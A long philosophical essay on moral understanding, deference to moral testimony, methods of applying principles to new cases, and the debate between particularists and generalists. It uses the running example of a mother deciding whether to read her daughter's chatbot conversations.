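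People want a test of new cases to show what someone will do when nobody has pointed out the relevant facts, and Sliwa's account seems closer to that aim. Hills's account is closer when they want the right verdict for the right reason. An examiner who wants both has to give the learner a case that contains the reason without pointing it out, and then ask what the reason was.

### Should Eleanor have asked?

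Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, argues that we often do better to ask others about moral questions, even though the value of understanding might seem to favour working them out for ourselves. For example, Susan can't decide whether her friends' pranks on a new girl in her class are teasing or bullying. She has good reason to distrust her own judgement because they are her friends, but if she tried to correct for that, she might overdo it and object to harmless jokes. Someone outside the group is better placed to tell. Other people may also have had more practice at recognising unfairness, which Sliwa compares to reading X-rays, where a beginner has to see a great many before she can tell a disease from a harmless blotch.

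Sliwa thinks the odd cases are odd for other reasons. Sam stands by a lake in an expensive new suit, watching a child drown, and phones a friend to ask whether he should save it. We are appalled that he needs to ask, but since he does, calling is the best thing he can do. Eleanor can reasonably be unsure about her question, but it is also controversial, so an equally sensible friend might have told her the opposite. Similarly, someone who owns a possible Monet can't settle whether it is genuine by picking one of the experts who disagree about it. Howell objects that controversy can't be the problem, because it seems even worse to take someone's word that torturing people for fun is wrong. But Sliwa can reply that, as with Sam, we are shocked that the person doesn't already know.

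Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, makes a general case for deferring, based on the duty to reduce one's risk of acting wrongly. *Moral Deference* gives the same argument and concludes that deferring to a moral expert can be admirable, and even obligatory. If Susan's aunt is more likely than Susan to be right about the pranks, and nothing else is at stake, it is hard to see how Susan could justify relying on her own judgment to the new girl.

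Hills agrees that children have to take moral claims on trust, and that adults who lack the necessary experience, or are bad at weighing one value against another, may do better to trust someone too. But she thinks they still lack something when they do. Suppose a gravely ill friend asks you to help her die, and you do what your priest tells you. If he is right, you both know what to do, but only he has responded to the reasons. If he gave you no reasons, you don't know what made the action right. Hills thinks such an action can't have full moral worth. In *Becoming One’s Own Moral Compass*, Altepeter quotes her phrase for the ideal, a person who is "her own moral compass" and does not merely have access to one.

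One can accept this ideal and still consult the priest. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) grants that testimony gives us at best knowledge rather than understanding, but denies that we would understand any better if we ignored it. Sliwa similarly argues that if Sam deserves less than full credit for rescuing the child, it is because of his ignorance, which he would not have remedied by refusing to telephone.

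The advantage of understanding over knowledge alone is easiest to see in later cases. Susan now knows that these pranks are bullying. If she also understands why, she can judge the next ones herself; otherwise, she has to ask again. Even if she could ask Google Morals every time, she would still be at a disadvantage, because the app answers only the questions that people type into it. Martin didn't wonder whether he might read the flatmate's phone, so he would have had no reason to consult anything.

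Howell thinks that even someone with moral understanding can be seriously deficient. He imagines Urkel, who knows moral theory thoroughly but has no moral intuitions of his own. Urkel gets his basic judgements from the app, for instance that it is bad to cause unnecessary pain, and works out and explains the rest himself. He would do very well on new cases. Howell grants that Urkel has understanding but finds him deficient because his beliefs have so little to do with his character. A generous person who believes she should give also wants to give and takes some pleasure in it. Like Urkel, Ruth could explain perfectly why she should leave the phone alone and yet not care much about her flatmate.

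### Innocent reasons for failing

Even if understanding includes the ability to handle new cases, people can have that ability and fail to use it. Sliwa gives the example of people who don't see why the death penalty is wrong (she assumes that it is) because someone has misled them about how courts impose it and whether it deters murderers. With accurate evidence, they would see why. Hills allows for such failures with the qualification "in the right sort of circumstances".

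Ignorance of the facts is the easiest of these excuses to check. Suppose that Ruth read the flatmate's messages because she mistook them for the household's shared shopping list. When the flatmate says that they were from her sister, Ruth is mortified. Martin, given the same information, says that a message still isn't a letter. An examiner can therefore supply the missing fact and ask again, but the correction can give the answer away. A flatmate would usually say "Those messages were from my sister" reproachfully, and Ruth could infer from the tone that reading them was wrong.

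Haste is also easy to check for. Sliwa mentions a doctor who asks a colleague to look at an X-ray because she is overworked and tired. Nobody would conclude that she can't read X-rays. Similarly, someone who answers forty moral questions in ten minutes may do worse than she would with more time, and an examiner can let her try again without the rush. Self-interest is harder to correct for. Sliwa describes a couple who wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer parents to pay more for their wedding. They may understand fairness well and still misjudge this case, because they will have to find the money themselves if the answer is no. More time would only help them find better arguments for the answer they want. An examiner could instead ask them the same question about another couple's wedding.

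Poor imagination is a more doubtful excuse. Before he saw the man avoid the puddle, Orwell knew all the relevant facts and was in no hurry. If he misjudged hanging because he couldn't picture what it does to somebody, he may have understood the principle and failed to apply it, or he may not have fully understood it. Hills does not include imagination among the six abilities, so on her view the failure might be innocent. For Sliwa, imagination is one of the ways people tell right from wrong, so a lack of it is a lack of understanding unless something else makes up for it. On her view, even ignorance of the facts is not always innocent. Eleanor's ignorance of farming does not show that she lacks the capacity for moral understanding, but it keeps her from understanding why eating meat is wrong.

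If Martin misjudges the cases of the phone, an email and a diary, even though the examiner has given him the facts and plenty of time, it also becomes hard to believe that circumstances keep stopping him from using an ability he has.

### Degrees and topics

People can understand a moral matter more or less well. On Hills's account, this is because they can have each of the six abilities to a greater or lesser extent, and on Sliwa's, because they can know more or less about why an act is wrong. Sliwa adds that whether someone counts as understanding depends on whom they are compared with, just as a drawer cleared of junk counts as empty unless it is compared with a vacuum chamber. Ruth understands privacy when compared with Martin, but she may not when compared with a judge who has heard privacy cases for twenty years.

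A person's moral understanding also varies by subject. Sliwa suggests that someone who grew up with many siblings may be quicker to see unfairness than an only child, and that a minority student may be better than her white classmates at telling a racist joke from a merely tasteless one. She adds that background doesn't guarantee such understanding. The philosophers who can't see the unfair treatment of women may judge other matters very well. So a test on phones and diaries can show something about Ruth's grasp of privacy, but very little about whether she would recognise an unfair wage.

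Harder cases within one subject can show how far someone's understanding goes. Ruth gets the phone case right. Then her grandmother dies and leaves a drawer full of letters. Ruth's reason in the phone case was that people should decide who knows what they write to one another. Since her grandmother can no longer decide anything, Ruth might conclude that she may now read all the letters. Someone with a better grasp of the reason might ask whether her grandmother had said what she wanted done with them, and might remember that the people who wrote to her also had a say and that some of them are still alive.

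## How does one get from a principle to a verdict on a new case?

Years after the episode with the flatmate's phone, Ruth has a 15-year-old daughter, Clara, who messages a chatbot most evenings. One night Clara goes to bed and leaves the conversation open on the family computer. She has seemed low for a fortnight, but Ruth knows of nothing that suggests she is in danger. Clara has never given Ruth permission to read the messages, and Ruth has never warned her that she might. May Ruth read them?

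The simplest way to get from a principle to a verdict is to deduce it.

1. It is wrong to read other people's letters without their permission.
2. These messages are somebody else's letters, and Ruth has no permission to read them.
3. So it is wrong for Ruth to read these messages.

If the first two lines are true, so is the third. The hard part is arriving at line 2. Letters go to a person, while Clara's messages went to a program. A flatmate's letters are none of Ruth's business, but a 15-year-old daughter's may be partly her business. Logic doesn't settle whether these differences matter. Beauchamp (2003), in *The Nature of Applied Ethics*, discusses this as the gap between theory and practice. A principle such as "respect the autonomy of others" seems to need supplementing with model cases of right action, facts and practical experience, but he thinks it is hard to say exactly how.

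### Rules for applying rules

Ruth might look for a further rule about which messages count as letters. Suppose she decides that messages count as letters if the writer meant only the recipient to read them. She then has to decide whether a chatbot is a recipient. She could add that a recipient is whoever or whatever the writer expects to answer, but then she has to decide whether Clara wanted answers or was only thinking aloud. If Ruth needed another rule each time, she would never reach a verdict.

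Immanuel Kant gave the general form of this argument in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He defined judgement as the capacity to "distinguish whether something falls under a given rule" (translation from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Aesthetics and Teleology*). General logic contains no instructions for doing this, because any instruction would be another rule, and people would need judgement to apply it. Kant concluded that judgement is a talent people can practise but cannot be taught. A doctor, judge or politician may know many excellent rules, and even teach them well, yet blunder when he applies them. He may understand a rule in the abstract but be unable to see whether a case falls under it, or he may have had too little practice with examples and real cases.

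Kant thought that examples sharpen judgement, but that they seldom fit a rule exactly and that people who rely on them get used to treating rules as formulas. Martin treated the letter rule in this way.

Because of the regress, Ruth must at some point see whether a rule applies without consulting another rule, but she may still be able to defend her conclusion. Philosophers and lawyers have developed several methods for this step. They all require judgement, but they give her more definite questions to answer than "is this a letter?"

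### What is the rule for?

Lawyers have argued about this step for decades, often using a rule that H. L. A. Hart made up. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagined a law against taking vehicles into a public park. The law plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart thought that general words must have a core of settled meaning, or people could not communicate, but that a penumbra of debatable cases surrounds it. "Fact situations do not await us neatly labeled, creased, and folded", he wrote, so in the penumbra someone has to decide whether roller skates count, and they can't deduce the answer. Hart granted that some idea of what the law ought to be seems to make one decision better than another.

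Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that people rely on a rule's purpose even in the core. We readily exclude a noisy car from the park because it would defeat the rule's purpose, whether that is to keep the park quiet or to keep walkers safe. But if local patriots wanted to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal as a memorial, it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. At three in the morning, the police arrest a passenger who has fallen asleep in his seat while waiting for a delayed train. They also arrest a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but hasn't fallen asleep yet. Fuller clearly thinks a judge could fine the second man and free the first without being unfaithful to the law.

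Fuller's examples may prove less than he wanted. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, points out that the truck is a puzzle only because a truck is a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought of the rule. So the words have meaning apart from the purpose, and the two can conflict. Schauer's example from a real case is *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which Elmer Palmer had murdered his grandfather and stood to inherit under the will. The New York judges disagreed about whether he should inherit, but both sides accepted that the statute, read literally, gave him the property. Ordinary people seem to consider both words and purpose. Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida, in *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, found that a rule's text had more effect than its purpose on judgements about whether someone had broken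 it, although moral purposes influenced spontaneous judgements.

No legislature passed "do not read other people's letters", so Ruth is less bound by its wording than a judge is by a statute's, and she can go straight to its purpose. She has always thought that it lets people decide who knows what they write to one another. The chatbot has no confidences for her to betray, so much of that purpose is missing here. But diaries are private too, and nobody receives them. Perhaps the rule has the wider purpose of letting people put their thoughts into words without an audience they haven't chosen. In that case it covers Clara's messages, and Ruth should close the window without reading them.

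A sceptic will object that Ruth has simply chosen the description that gives this answer. The park rule has the same problem. A bicycle is quiet but can run into people, so whether it may enter depends on whether the rule is for quiet or for safety. Fuller could reply that many cases get the same verdict however one describes the purpose, which is why the noisy car is easy. In harder cases, Ruth can test a description by asking whether it explains the verdicts she is already sure of. The narrower purpose doesn't explain why she may not read a diary. That gives her a reason to prefer the wider one, and the reason doesn't depend on what she wants to do tonight.

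### Making the principle more precise

Ruth could also rewrite the principle until it plainly covers her case. Henry Richardson proposed this method, which he called specification, in *Specifying norms as a way to resolve concrete ethical problems* (1990). Someone who specifies a principle adds clauses about who should do what, to whom, when, how or why. Following the narrower principle must still be a way of following the original. Once the principle is precise enough, Ruth can deduce a verdict from it.

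Ruth starts with "respect other people's private writing", which doesn't mention parents. She also accepts "protect your children from serious harm", and the two may conflict tonight. So she specifies the first: "Parents should not read a teenager's private writing, including messages to a chatbot, unless they have specific evidence of serious danger and have tried asking her." A fortnight of low spirits is not specific evidence, and Ruth hasn't asked, so she should leave the messages alone. She can also apply the new principle next month and explain it to Clara in advance.

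Furlan, in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, describes how widely ethicists have adopted the method. Paulo (2016), in *Specifying Specification*, treats it as an attempt to keep a stable connection between the foundations of an ethical theory and its later use. The danger is that anyone can write a clause to suit themselves. If Ruth were merely curious, she could add "unless the other party is a machine" or "unless the parent owns the computer", and then correctly deduce that she may read on.

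Richardson argues that a specification is justified by how well it coheres with everything else the person accepts. Ruth can check for this coherence. If writing addressed to a machine is open to others, so are the questions about her health that she types into a search engine. If the owner of a device may read whatever is on it, her employer may read the messages she sends her husband from an office laptop. She accepts neither conclusion. The clause about danger fits her other judgments better, because she would also break down a locked bathroom door if she thought Clara had collapsed behind it, but not to find out what Clara was doing.

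This works for Ruth because her other convictions leave Clara some privacy. Suppose a father thinks that children have no claim to privacy, and opens his son's post and searches his room. He can specify the principle so that it permits reading the messages, and the result will be fully consistent with his other beliefs. Checking for coherence exposes a clause that someone has added just to suit the case, but it is much less useful against someone whose beliefs are consistent but wrong.

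### Weighing several principles

W. D. Ross, a British philosopher writing in 1930, thought that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, helping others and not harming them. Each is a prima facie duty, meaning it settles what to do unless a weightier duty opposes it. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress later brought a similar approach to medical ethics, with four principles: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. The principles have no fixed ranking, so when they conflict, one has to work out which matters most in the circumstances.

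Ruth would begin by listing the duties that bear on her choice. She should respect Clara's wish to decide who reads her thoughts, and she should not damage the trust between them. She should also protect Clara. This last duty can be very weighty, but tonight the only reason to put it above the other two is Clara's low mood. Ruth would then look for an option that satisfies all three, and an easy one is to talk to Clara at breakfast. If Clara refused to talk and got worse, the duty to protect her might outweigh the others. Even then, Ruth would have a reason to read as little as possible and to tell Clara afterwards.

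Weighing can lead to a different verdict from Ruth's specified principle. Suppose that over the next month Clara stops seeing her friends, leaves the orchestra, eats less and insists that she is fine. None of this is specific evidence of serious danger, so the principle still forbids Ruth to look. If she weighs, each sign counts for something, and together they may eventually justify looking. She could change her principle to allow for "strong evidence, taken together", but she would then have to weigh the signs to judge how strong the evidence was. The drawback of weighing is that she can't tell Clara in advance when she would look.

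The usual objection to weighing principles is that there is no standard for how much weight each one gets. Two careful parents might agree on every consideration and still disagree about which matters more, and a parent who wanted to snoop all along can always claim to have weighed them. Beauchamp, in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms*, replies that judgement is unavoidable wherever principles conflict, in law as much as in ethics, and that it isn't arbitrary as long as the person stays within what the principles demand. He accepts that the principles can't resolve every conflict by themselves and that using them well takes character and moral insight. His reply answers the snooping parent's claim, since curiosity is not one of the duties and a parent who acts on it hasn't weighed them. It doesn't settle which of the two careful parents is right, and Beauchamp may be content with that.

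### Arguing from settled cases

Casuistry is the practice of judging a hard case by comparing it with cases whose verdicts are already clear. It flourished in the sixteenth century and later became a byword for clever excuses. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defended it in their 1988 book *The Abuse of Casuistry*. Gaffney's review, also titled *The Abuse of Casuistry*, explains that their interest grew out of a project sponsored by Congress to find ethical guidelines for research on human subjects. Jonsen and Toulmin reported that the project's commissioners often agreed about particular cases but justified their verdicts with different principles. Gaffney thinks the best historical chapters are those on usury, equivocation and killing to avenge an insult. In the case of usury, theologians who condemned charging for a loan came to accept that a lender could ask for compensation if making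 the loan had caused him a loss.

*Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics* divides the method into three parts. "Morphology" means finding the structure a case shares with others of its kind and the arguments that usually apply to them. "Taxonomy" means placing the case in a series of similar cases and comparing it with a paradigm, a case about which there is no real doubt. "Kinetics" concerns how one case changes the way other cases are judged, since unprecedented circumstances can turn a marginal case into a new paradigm.

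Ruth is sure that it would be wrong to read Clara's diary out of curiosity, and that it would be acceptable to read Clara's messages to a forty-year-old man who had asked Clara to meet him at a hotel. Emails to a school counsellor and notes passed in class fall in between. The chatbot is like the diary in that Clara confides in it and nobody else takes part. But unlike a diary, it answers. It might encourage a girl who is unhappy about her weight to skip meals, and in that respect it is more like an adult Ruth has never met. Most parents would think they were entitled to find out what such an adult had been telling their daughter.

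The comparison with a stranger raises a concern Ruth missed when she thought about the purpose of the letter rule. The rule protects what Clara writes, but Ruth may also have reason to worry about what Clara reads. Ruth would close the window if she went by the rule's purpose, but the likeness to a stranger may entitle her to look at the chatbot's replies. She could hardly read them, though, without learning much of what Clara had said.

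The choice of paradigm therefore matters a great deal. *Getting Down to Cases* says that one problem with Jonsen and Toulmin's approach is the difficulty of telling which cases are morally significant. It also raises doubts about whether the approach gives a definite answer and whether people will agree on it. A casuist can reply that Ruth has to compare the chatbot with the whole series of cases, not just one, and account for the differences. If she says that it is like a stranger, she must say what is worrying about strangers and whether that is true of this chatbot. A stranger may want to exploit Clara, which a program presumably doesn't, but both can give her dangerous advice.

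This is a good reply, but it makes casuistry look less independent of principles. To say that the advice matters and that the stranger's age doesn't, Ruth needs some view about which features bear on the verdict. Particularists, who deny that good judgement depends on true general principles, would say she can see this in the particular case.

### Judging like cases alike

Ruth is not a neutral judge, because she badly wants to know what is in the messages. The philosopher R. M. Hare proposed a method that addresses this kind of bias. He held that anyone who makes a moral judgement has to make the same judgement about every case with the same general features, no matter who is in which position. In *Freedom and reason*, Hare (1963) regards this as a point of logic and denies that anything substantially moral follows from it alone. It can test moral judgements only when combined with his view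 that sincerely judging that someone ought to do something means prescribing it, which involves wanting it to happen.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* sets out Hare's best-known example. A owes money to B, who owes money to C, and the law lets creditors have their debtors imprisoned. B can decide to imprison A. But if he says that he *ought* to, he commits himself to a principle under which C ought to imprison him, and he is unlikely to want that. The argument applies even if B owes nobody anything, because he must still be willing to go to prison in an imagined case where he is the debtor.

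If Ruth judges that she may read Clara's messages, she has to accept that any parent in the same circumstances may do so, even in an imagined case where she is the 15-year-old. She might remember what she wrote at that age and change her mind. Her principle doesn't have to be broad. Hare distinguished universal principles, which don't refer to particular individuals, from general ones, which cover a wide range of acts or people. "Always give true evidence on oath" covers much less than "always tell the truth", but both are universal. So Ruth's principle may mention the child's age, her low mood and the shared computer, as long as it doesn't mention Clara.

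Someone with a strong enough ideal can pass this test and still read the messages. The father down the road may sincerely say, "If I were the boy, I should want my father to read everything." Hare called such a person a fanatic, and in 1963 he conceded that the argument didn't work against him. Hare later tried to fix this by arguing that, to imagine being the boy, the father has to give the boy's wishes the weight they would have if they were his own. The father's ideal then counts as just one preference, and Hare thought that letting it override stronger ones was a kind of egoism. On this version, the father fails the test if his son's wish for privacy is stronger than his own wish for openness, even though his specified principle coheres with all his other beliefs.

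One problem with this reply is that it turns Hare's method into a form of utilitarianism that aims to satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many people doubted whether such a specific theory could be derived from the meaning of "ought". It also isn't clear which preferences count. Suppose a neighbour fervently wants all parents to read their children's messages, though he will never find out whether Ruth does. If every preference counts, so does his, but it is hard to see why it should count against Clara. Hare acknowledged that he had not fully worked this out. Psychologists have begun to test the separate question of whether people reason by universalising when they meet a new case.

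### What would an examiner accept?

Suppose an examiner puts Ruth's question to several people. One answers, "It's like a diary, except that a diary doesn't answer back, so I'd want to know what the chatbot was telling her." If the mark scheme gives points for naming autonomy and the prevention of harm, this answer scores nothing, although a casuist would think it very good because the person picks an apt comparison and notices where it breaks down. Another person says, "Not unless I had real evidence of danger and had already asked her." An examiner looking for signs of weighing may think this is a memorized rule. To find out, he would have to ask why the exception is for danger and not for curiosity, and check whether the reason is consistent with what the person says about bathroom doors and office laptops.

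The other methods have their own standards for a good answer. Someone who reasons from a rule's purpose should be able to say what the rule protects and show that this explains familiar cases as well as the new one. Someone who weighs considerations should mention those that were outweighed, and perhaps what Ruth would still owe Clara if she read the messages. Someone who universalises may say only "I'd have hated it at her age". On Hare's account, this is a good answer if the person would stand by the same verdict in either position, even though it sounds like just a report of feeling.

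An examiner also can't insist on a single verdict, since the methods don't always lead to the same one. A careful person could conclude that Ruth should close the window, or that she may check what the chatbot has been saying. But some answers fail by any of these standards. Martin could have answered "Yes, because it isn't a letter," but that ignores what the rule is for, and anyone who gave it would hardly accept it from someone who had read their own messages.

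## Can someone judge new cases well without principles?

Every method Ruth tried on Clara's messages relied on a principle at some point. Even casuistry, which starts from cases, seemed to need a view about which features matter. Particularists think that good moral judgement does not depend on true general principles, and that Ruth could therefore have managed without one. Generalists disagree. If particularists are right, someone could understand new cases and judge them well without having any principle to extend.

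The best-known particularist is the British philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who sets out the view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. He distinguishes absolute principles from contributory ones. Under an absolute principle, every act of a certain kind is wrong, whatever else is true of it. Under a contributory principle, such as one of Ross's prima facie duties, a feature always counts for or against an act, but other features may outweigh it. Absolute principles are easier to challenge. Few people would say that someone acted wrongly if she broke a promise to meet a friend for lunch in order to help a car crash victim. Dancy thinks contributory principles fail too.

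### Dancy's argument

His main argument has four steps.

1. A feature that counts in favour of an act in one case can count against an act in another, or not count at all.
2. So reasons do not behave uniformly from case to case.
3. A moral principle requires some feature to behave uniformly.
4. So good moral judgement does not rest on principles.

Pleasure illustrates line 1. If Clara enjoys playing in the orchestra, that is a reason for her to keep playing. If a boy enjoys tormenting a cat, his enjoyment seems to be no reason to let him go on. A generalist may reply that it is a reason, but that the cat's pain outweighs it. We can test this reply by comparing him with a second boy who torments a cat in the same way but is bored and only doing it for a dare. If pleasure always counts in favour, the first boy's act is slightly better than the second's. Most people would say it is worse. A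 committed hedonist can still insist that it is slightly better, and that we are repelled by the boy's character.

Dancy gives similar examples. Wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that doesn't make it a better thing to do. The fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it when someone wants to protest against the law. He argues that reasons for belief also behave this way. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Dancy calls the claim in line 2 the holism of reasons, and he sees no grounds for thinking moral reasons are an exception.

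The weak point is the step to line 4, because reasons can vary in a regular way. A simple rule covers the drug: trust the colour you see unless you have taken it, in which case swap red and blue. Similarly, pleasure might always count in favour of an act unless someone takes it in another's suffering. Michael Ridge and Sean McKeever point out in *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016) that Kant arguably held a view like this, on which someone's happiness counts in favour of an act only if the happiness and the way of getting it are consistent with the moral law.

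Dancy objects that these longer principles don't distinguish reasons from the conditions that let them be reasons. Suppose Ruth has promised to feed a neighbour's fish. Her promise is a reason to feed them. The fact that nobody forced her to promise is what Dancy calls an enabling condition. It lets the promise be a reason, but it isn't a further reason to feed the fish. The distinction is real, but a generalist can accept it and write a principle that lists the reason and its conditions separately.

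Dancy also argues that if reasons are holistic, any principles that turned out to be true would be "cosmic accidents". Ridge and McKeever reply that this depends on what goodness is. If being good is being a pleasure without malice, it is no accident that malicious pleasures are an exception. They seem to be right, because holism shows only that reasons could vary without following any rule, not that they do. Given holism, though, Dancy can still ask generalists why a feature can be a reason in one case only if something guarantees when it will be one in others, and he thinks they have no good answer.

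### Learning from earlier cases

If a feature can count for or against an act, it is unclear how Ruth's experience with letters helped her with the phone. Dancy considers this the hardest of the objections that particularism makes moral thought irrational. He imagines an adolescent who has always refused to see the point of tact. One day the adolescent sees why it matters in a particular case, and afterwards he is tactful in other cases too. A generalist can say that the adolescent extracted a principle from the first case and applied it to the others.

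Dancy thinks he learned what kind of difference tact can make, and so what to look out for. It is reasonable to think "this mattered there, so it might well matter here" and then check, but not to conclude that it must matter here. According to *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, Dancy allows that a principle can serve as a "reminder" of the importance a feature can have.

Dancy compares this knowledge to knowing the word "and". People say "two and two make four", but also "And what do you think you are doing?" to a child they find downstairs in the middle of the night. Competent speakers know a range of uses and can understand a new one, though he thinks the uses share no core meaning. This is a plausible description of what experienced judges know, but it doesn't explain how they get from the old uses to the new one. A linguist might still find rules for "and" that speakers follow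 without knowing it.

### McDowell on what can't be written down

The philosopher John McDowell (1979) starts from the character of a good person. In *Virtue and Reason*, he argues that a kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness. She need not think of it as kindness and may simply describe it as "the thing to do", much as Sliwa's Julie does. But she must also notice when something matters more than a person's feelings. Suppose Ruth's grandmother left her piano to a cousin, and Ruth's brother, who loves it, would be hurt to lose it. A kind person sees that the important fact here is the cousin's right to the piano, though in another case it might be the brother's feelings.

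McDowell claims that nobody could write this person's outlook down as a set of rules. However subtle the code, applying it mechanically would sometimes seem wrong even to its author. This could happen without her views changing, because the code had never fully captured them. Kant had argued that people need judgement to apply a rule. McDowell goes further and denies that there is a complete rule to apply. In his view, a good person acts well because she sees the right fact as the important one. For example, she may be looking forward to a party when she learns that a friend is in trouble and would welcome company. Both facts could move her, but the friend's trouble stands out, so she misses the party. McDowell thinks no ranking of concerns made in advance could settle, for every situation, which fact should stand out.

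Someone might object that without a rule, nothing makes her judgements consistent, so she is only reacting to one case after another. McDowell answers with an example from Wittgenstein. A pupil learns to add 2 and correctly writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000. Then he writes 1004, 1008, and insists he is going on in the same way. Nothing he had written or said before ruled this out, since any finite run of answers fits more than one rule. We tend to imagine that a pupil who understands has something like clockwork in his mind that guarantees he will write 1002. McDowell thinks this adds nothing to our confidence in what the pupil will write next, because our only evidence for the clockwork is the same finite run of answers.

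McDowell thinks we are right to expect 1002 from our pupils, but that our confidence rests on the interests and reactions people share, including their sense of what is similar to what. If even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, then depending on it can't be a special defect of moral judgement. Someone who has run out of arguments about a hard case and says "But don't you see?" may still be right, and she can keep trying to persuade the other person by describing the case differently or explaining the point of the concept.

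This answers the objection, but it doesn't establish that morality can't be codified. McDowell accepts that anyone can write down the rule "Add 2", and moral rules might be like it. For the stronger claim, he relies mainly on it being implausible that a code could capture any reasonably adult moral outlook. That is a fair point against short codes, but a weaker one against very long ones. Ridge and McKeever add that if the argument applies to every concept, it may not threaten traditional moral theory much, since Kantians would be happy for the moral law to be no worse off than the laws of logic.

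### Is there a pattern to learn?

McDowell also suggested that the acts that fall under a moral concept may have nothing in common that someone without the concept could see. Philosophers call this the shapelessness thesis. A visitor who has no concept of cruelty might ask for examples and be told of a boy who pulls a cat's tail, a woman who reads out her sister's old love letters at a wedding, and a manager who lets a clerk go on hoping for a job that he has already given to someone else. The visitor may find nothing that connects these acts and sets them apart from a dentist drilling a tooth or a friend's teasing. He could memorise the list, but he couldn't tell whether a new act was cruel. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, quotes McDowell's 1981 claim that seeing why just those things belong together may require understanding the moral term itself.

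Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, begin with how ordinary facts guide our verdicts. We hear that someone broke a promise and think she acted wrongly. Then we hear that she had to break it to save a life, and we change our minds. When we hear that many more people died as a result, we change them back. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out their argument against shapelessness. People learn a word such as "right" or "cruel" from only finitely many examples, yet they can apply it correctly to acts they have never come across. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that the best explanation is that the examples share a pattern, which the learners have picked up.

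Wittgenstein's remarks on games seem to show how someone could judge new cases without principles. He thought that games have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities, like the members of a family. A first game may share one feature with a second, the second another with a third, and the third yet another with a fourth. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that all four still have something in common, since each has at least one of the three features. Unlike mere membership in a collection, which the members of any collection share, this pattern can at least guide someone to a new case, because a fifth game could also have one of the three features.

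Tsu also reports an objection from Jay Garfield, who argued that people can learn a pattern only if it is short and clear. If such a pattern lies behind the word "game", it is odd that nobody has managed to state it. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can reply that people may learn a pattern without being able to put it into words. Tsu thinks they would still need to explain how this happens. It does seem to happen with grammar, since children learn to hear that a sentence is wrong long before they can state the rule it breaks.

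A particularist can also accept that there is a pattern but say that it can be described only in moral terms. The boy, the sister and the manager are alike in being cruel. People learn to see this because they share human reactions to pain and humiliation. The visitor can't see it, just as someone with no sense of humour can't see what jokes have in common.

This reply is coherent, but it doesn't solve the puzzle about learning. A child learns about cruelty from what people do, say and feel. Most people on both sides also accept that two acts can't differ morally unless they differ in some non-moral way. If the child reliably tells cruel acts from kind ones, she must be responding to those non-moral differences. So Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right at least that some non-moral description, perhaps an enormously long one, would cover all the cases she gets right.

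But that description need not be a principle, since it might list thousands of alternatives without any hint of why any of them was wrong. Ridge and McKeever, who are generalists, report broad agreement that lists like this don't count as moral principles. Such a list would be impossible for a learner to use or an examiner to check. So the pattern argument shows that moral judgement depends on the facts in some learnable way, but not that good judges have principles.

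Particularists haven't shown that there is no shorter pattern, either. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature, and says that for all he knows it may be true or false. Even if it is true, he adds, it may not be unique to morality, because words like "pain" and "belief" may be shapeless in the same way.

### Principles that allow exceptions

Several philosophers accept that reasons vary but want to keep principles. McKeever and Ridge keep them by having each principle list its defeaters, the facts that stop a feature from counting. Suppose Ruth thinks of a funny remark at dinner. The remark's being funny is a reason to make it, but not if it would offend somebody or if nobody at the table would enjoy it. A principle about jokes could include these conditions, and if the list were complete, the principle would have no exceptions.

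McKeever and Ridge argue that judging new cases well depends on principles. On their view, a person of great practical wisdom can judge reliably in a full range of situations she has never met. They think this would be impossible unless there were a finite number of reasons and defeaters that worked in regular ways. She need not recite the principles, but she must grasp them at least implicitly. Mark Schroeder objects that this assumes more wisdom than anyone needs to have. Others think moral wisdom is a skill that works in many situations but can fail when circumstances are utterly new. The experienced doctors who couldn't agree whether the first patients on ventilators were dead seem to fit this description.

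Mark Lance and Margaret Little think moral principles describe what holds in normal, or "privileged", conditions, and they don't try to list the exceptions. On their view, "lying is wrong" is true in the way that "tigers have stripes" is true, even though some tigers have none. In a card game that depends on bluffing, lying is part of the fun, so the usual objection to it doesn't apply, rather than being overridden by a weightier duty. Richard Holton's version is narrower. He reads the principle as "if an act is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong", where "that's it" means that no other principle supersedes this one. That works well when a murderer at the door asks where his victim is, but less well for the card game. Väyrynen also defends principles with a built-in allowance for exceptions, and thinks they are enough to explain how a wise person judges new cases.

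A hedged principle can be more informative than "lying is wrong except when it isn't" if only the exceptions need explaining. When Ruth's flatmate lies about who broke a cup, nobody has to explain why the lie counts against what she did. If she lies to get a friend to a surprise party and this doesn't count against her, there must be some explanation, such as that the friend will be glad of it within the hour. A learner can thus use the principle to decide what to assume until something unusual turns up. To recognise the unusual, she still needs the kind of perception that McDowell describes, so Lance and Little have conceded a good deal to the particularist.

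### Churchland's prototypes

Paul Churchland, a philosopher who draws on neuroscience, has proposed an account of how people could judge new cases without consulting rules. He thinks the brain learns moral categories from many examples and forms a prototype, or typical instance, of each. When someone meets a new case, her brain matches it to the prototype it seems to fit, which leads her to expect certain things and prepares her to respond in a certain way. Sometimes the prototype is the wrong one, and her expectations fail one after another until the case suddenly looks different and she realises she has misunderstood it.

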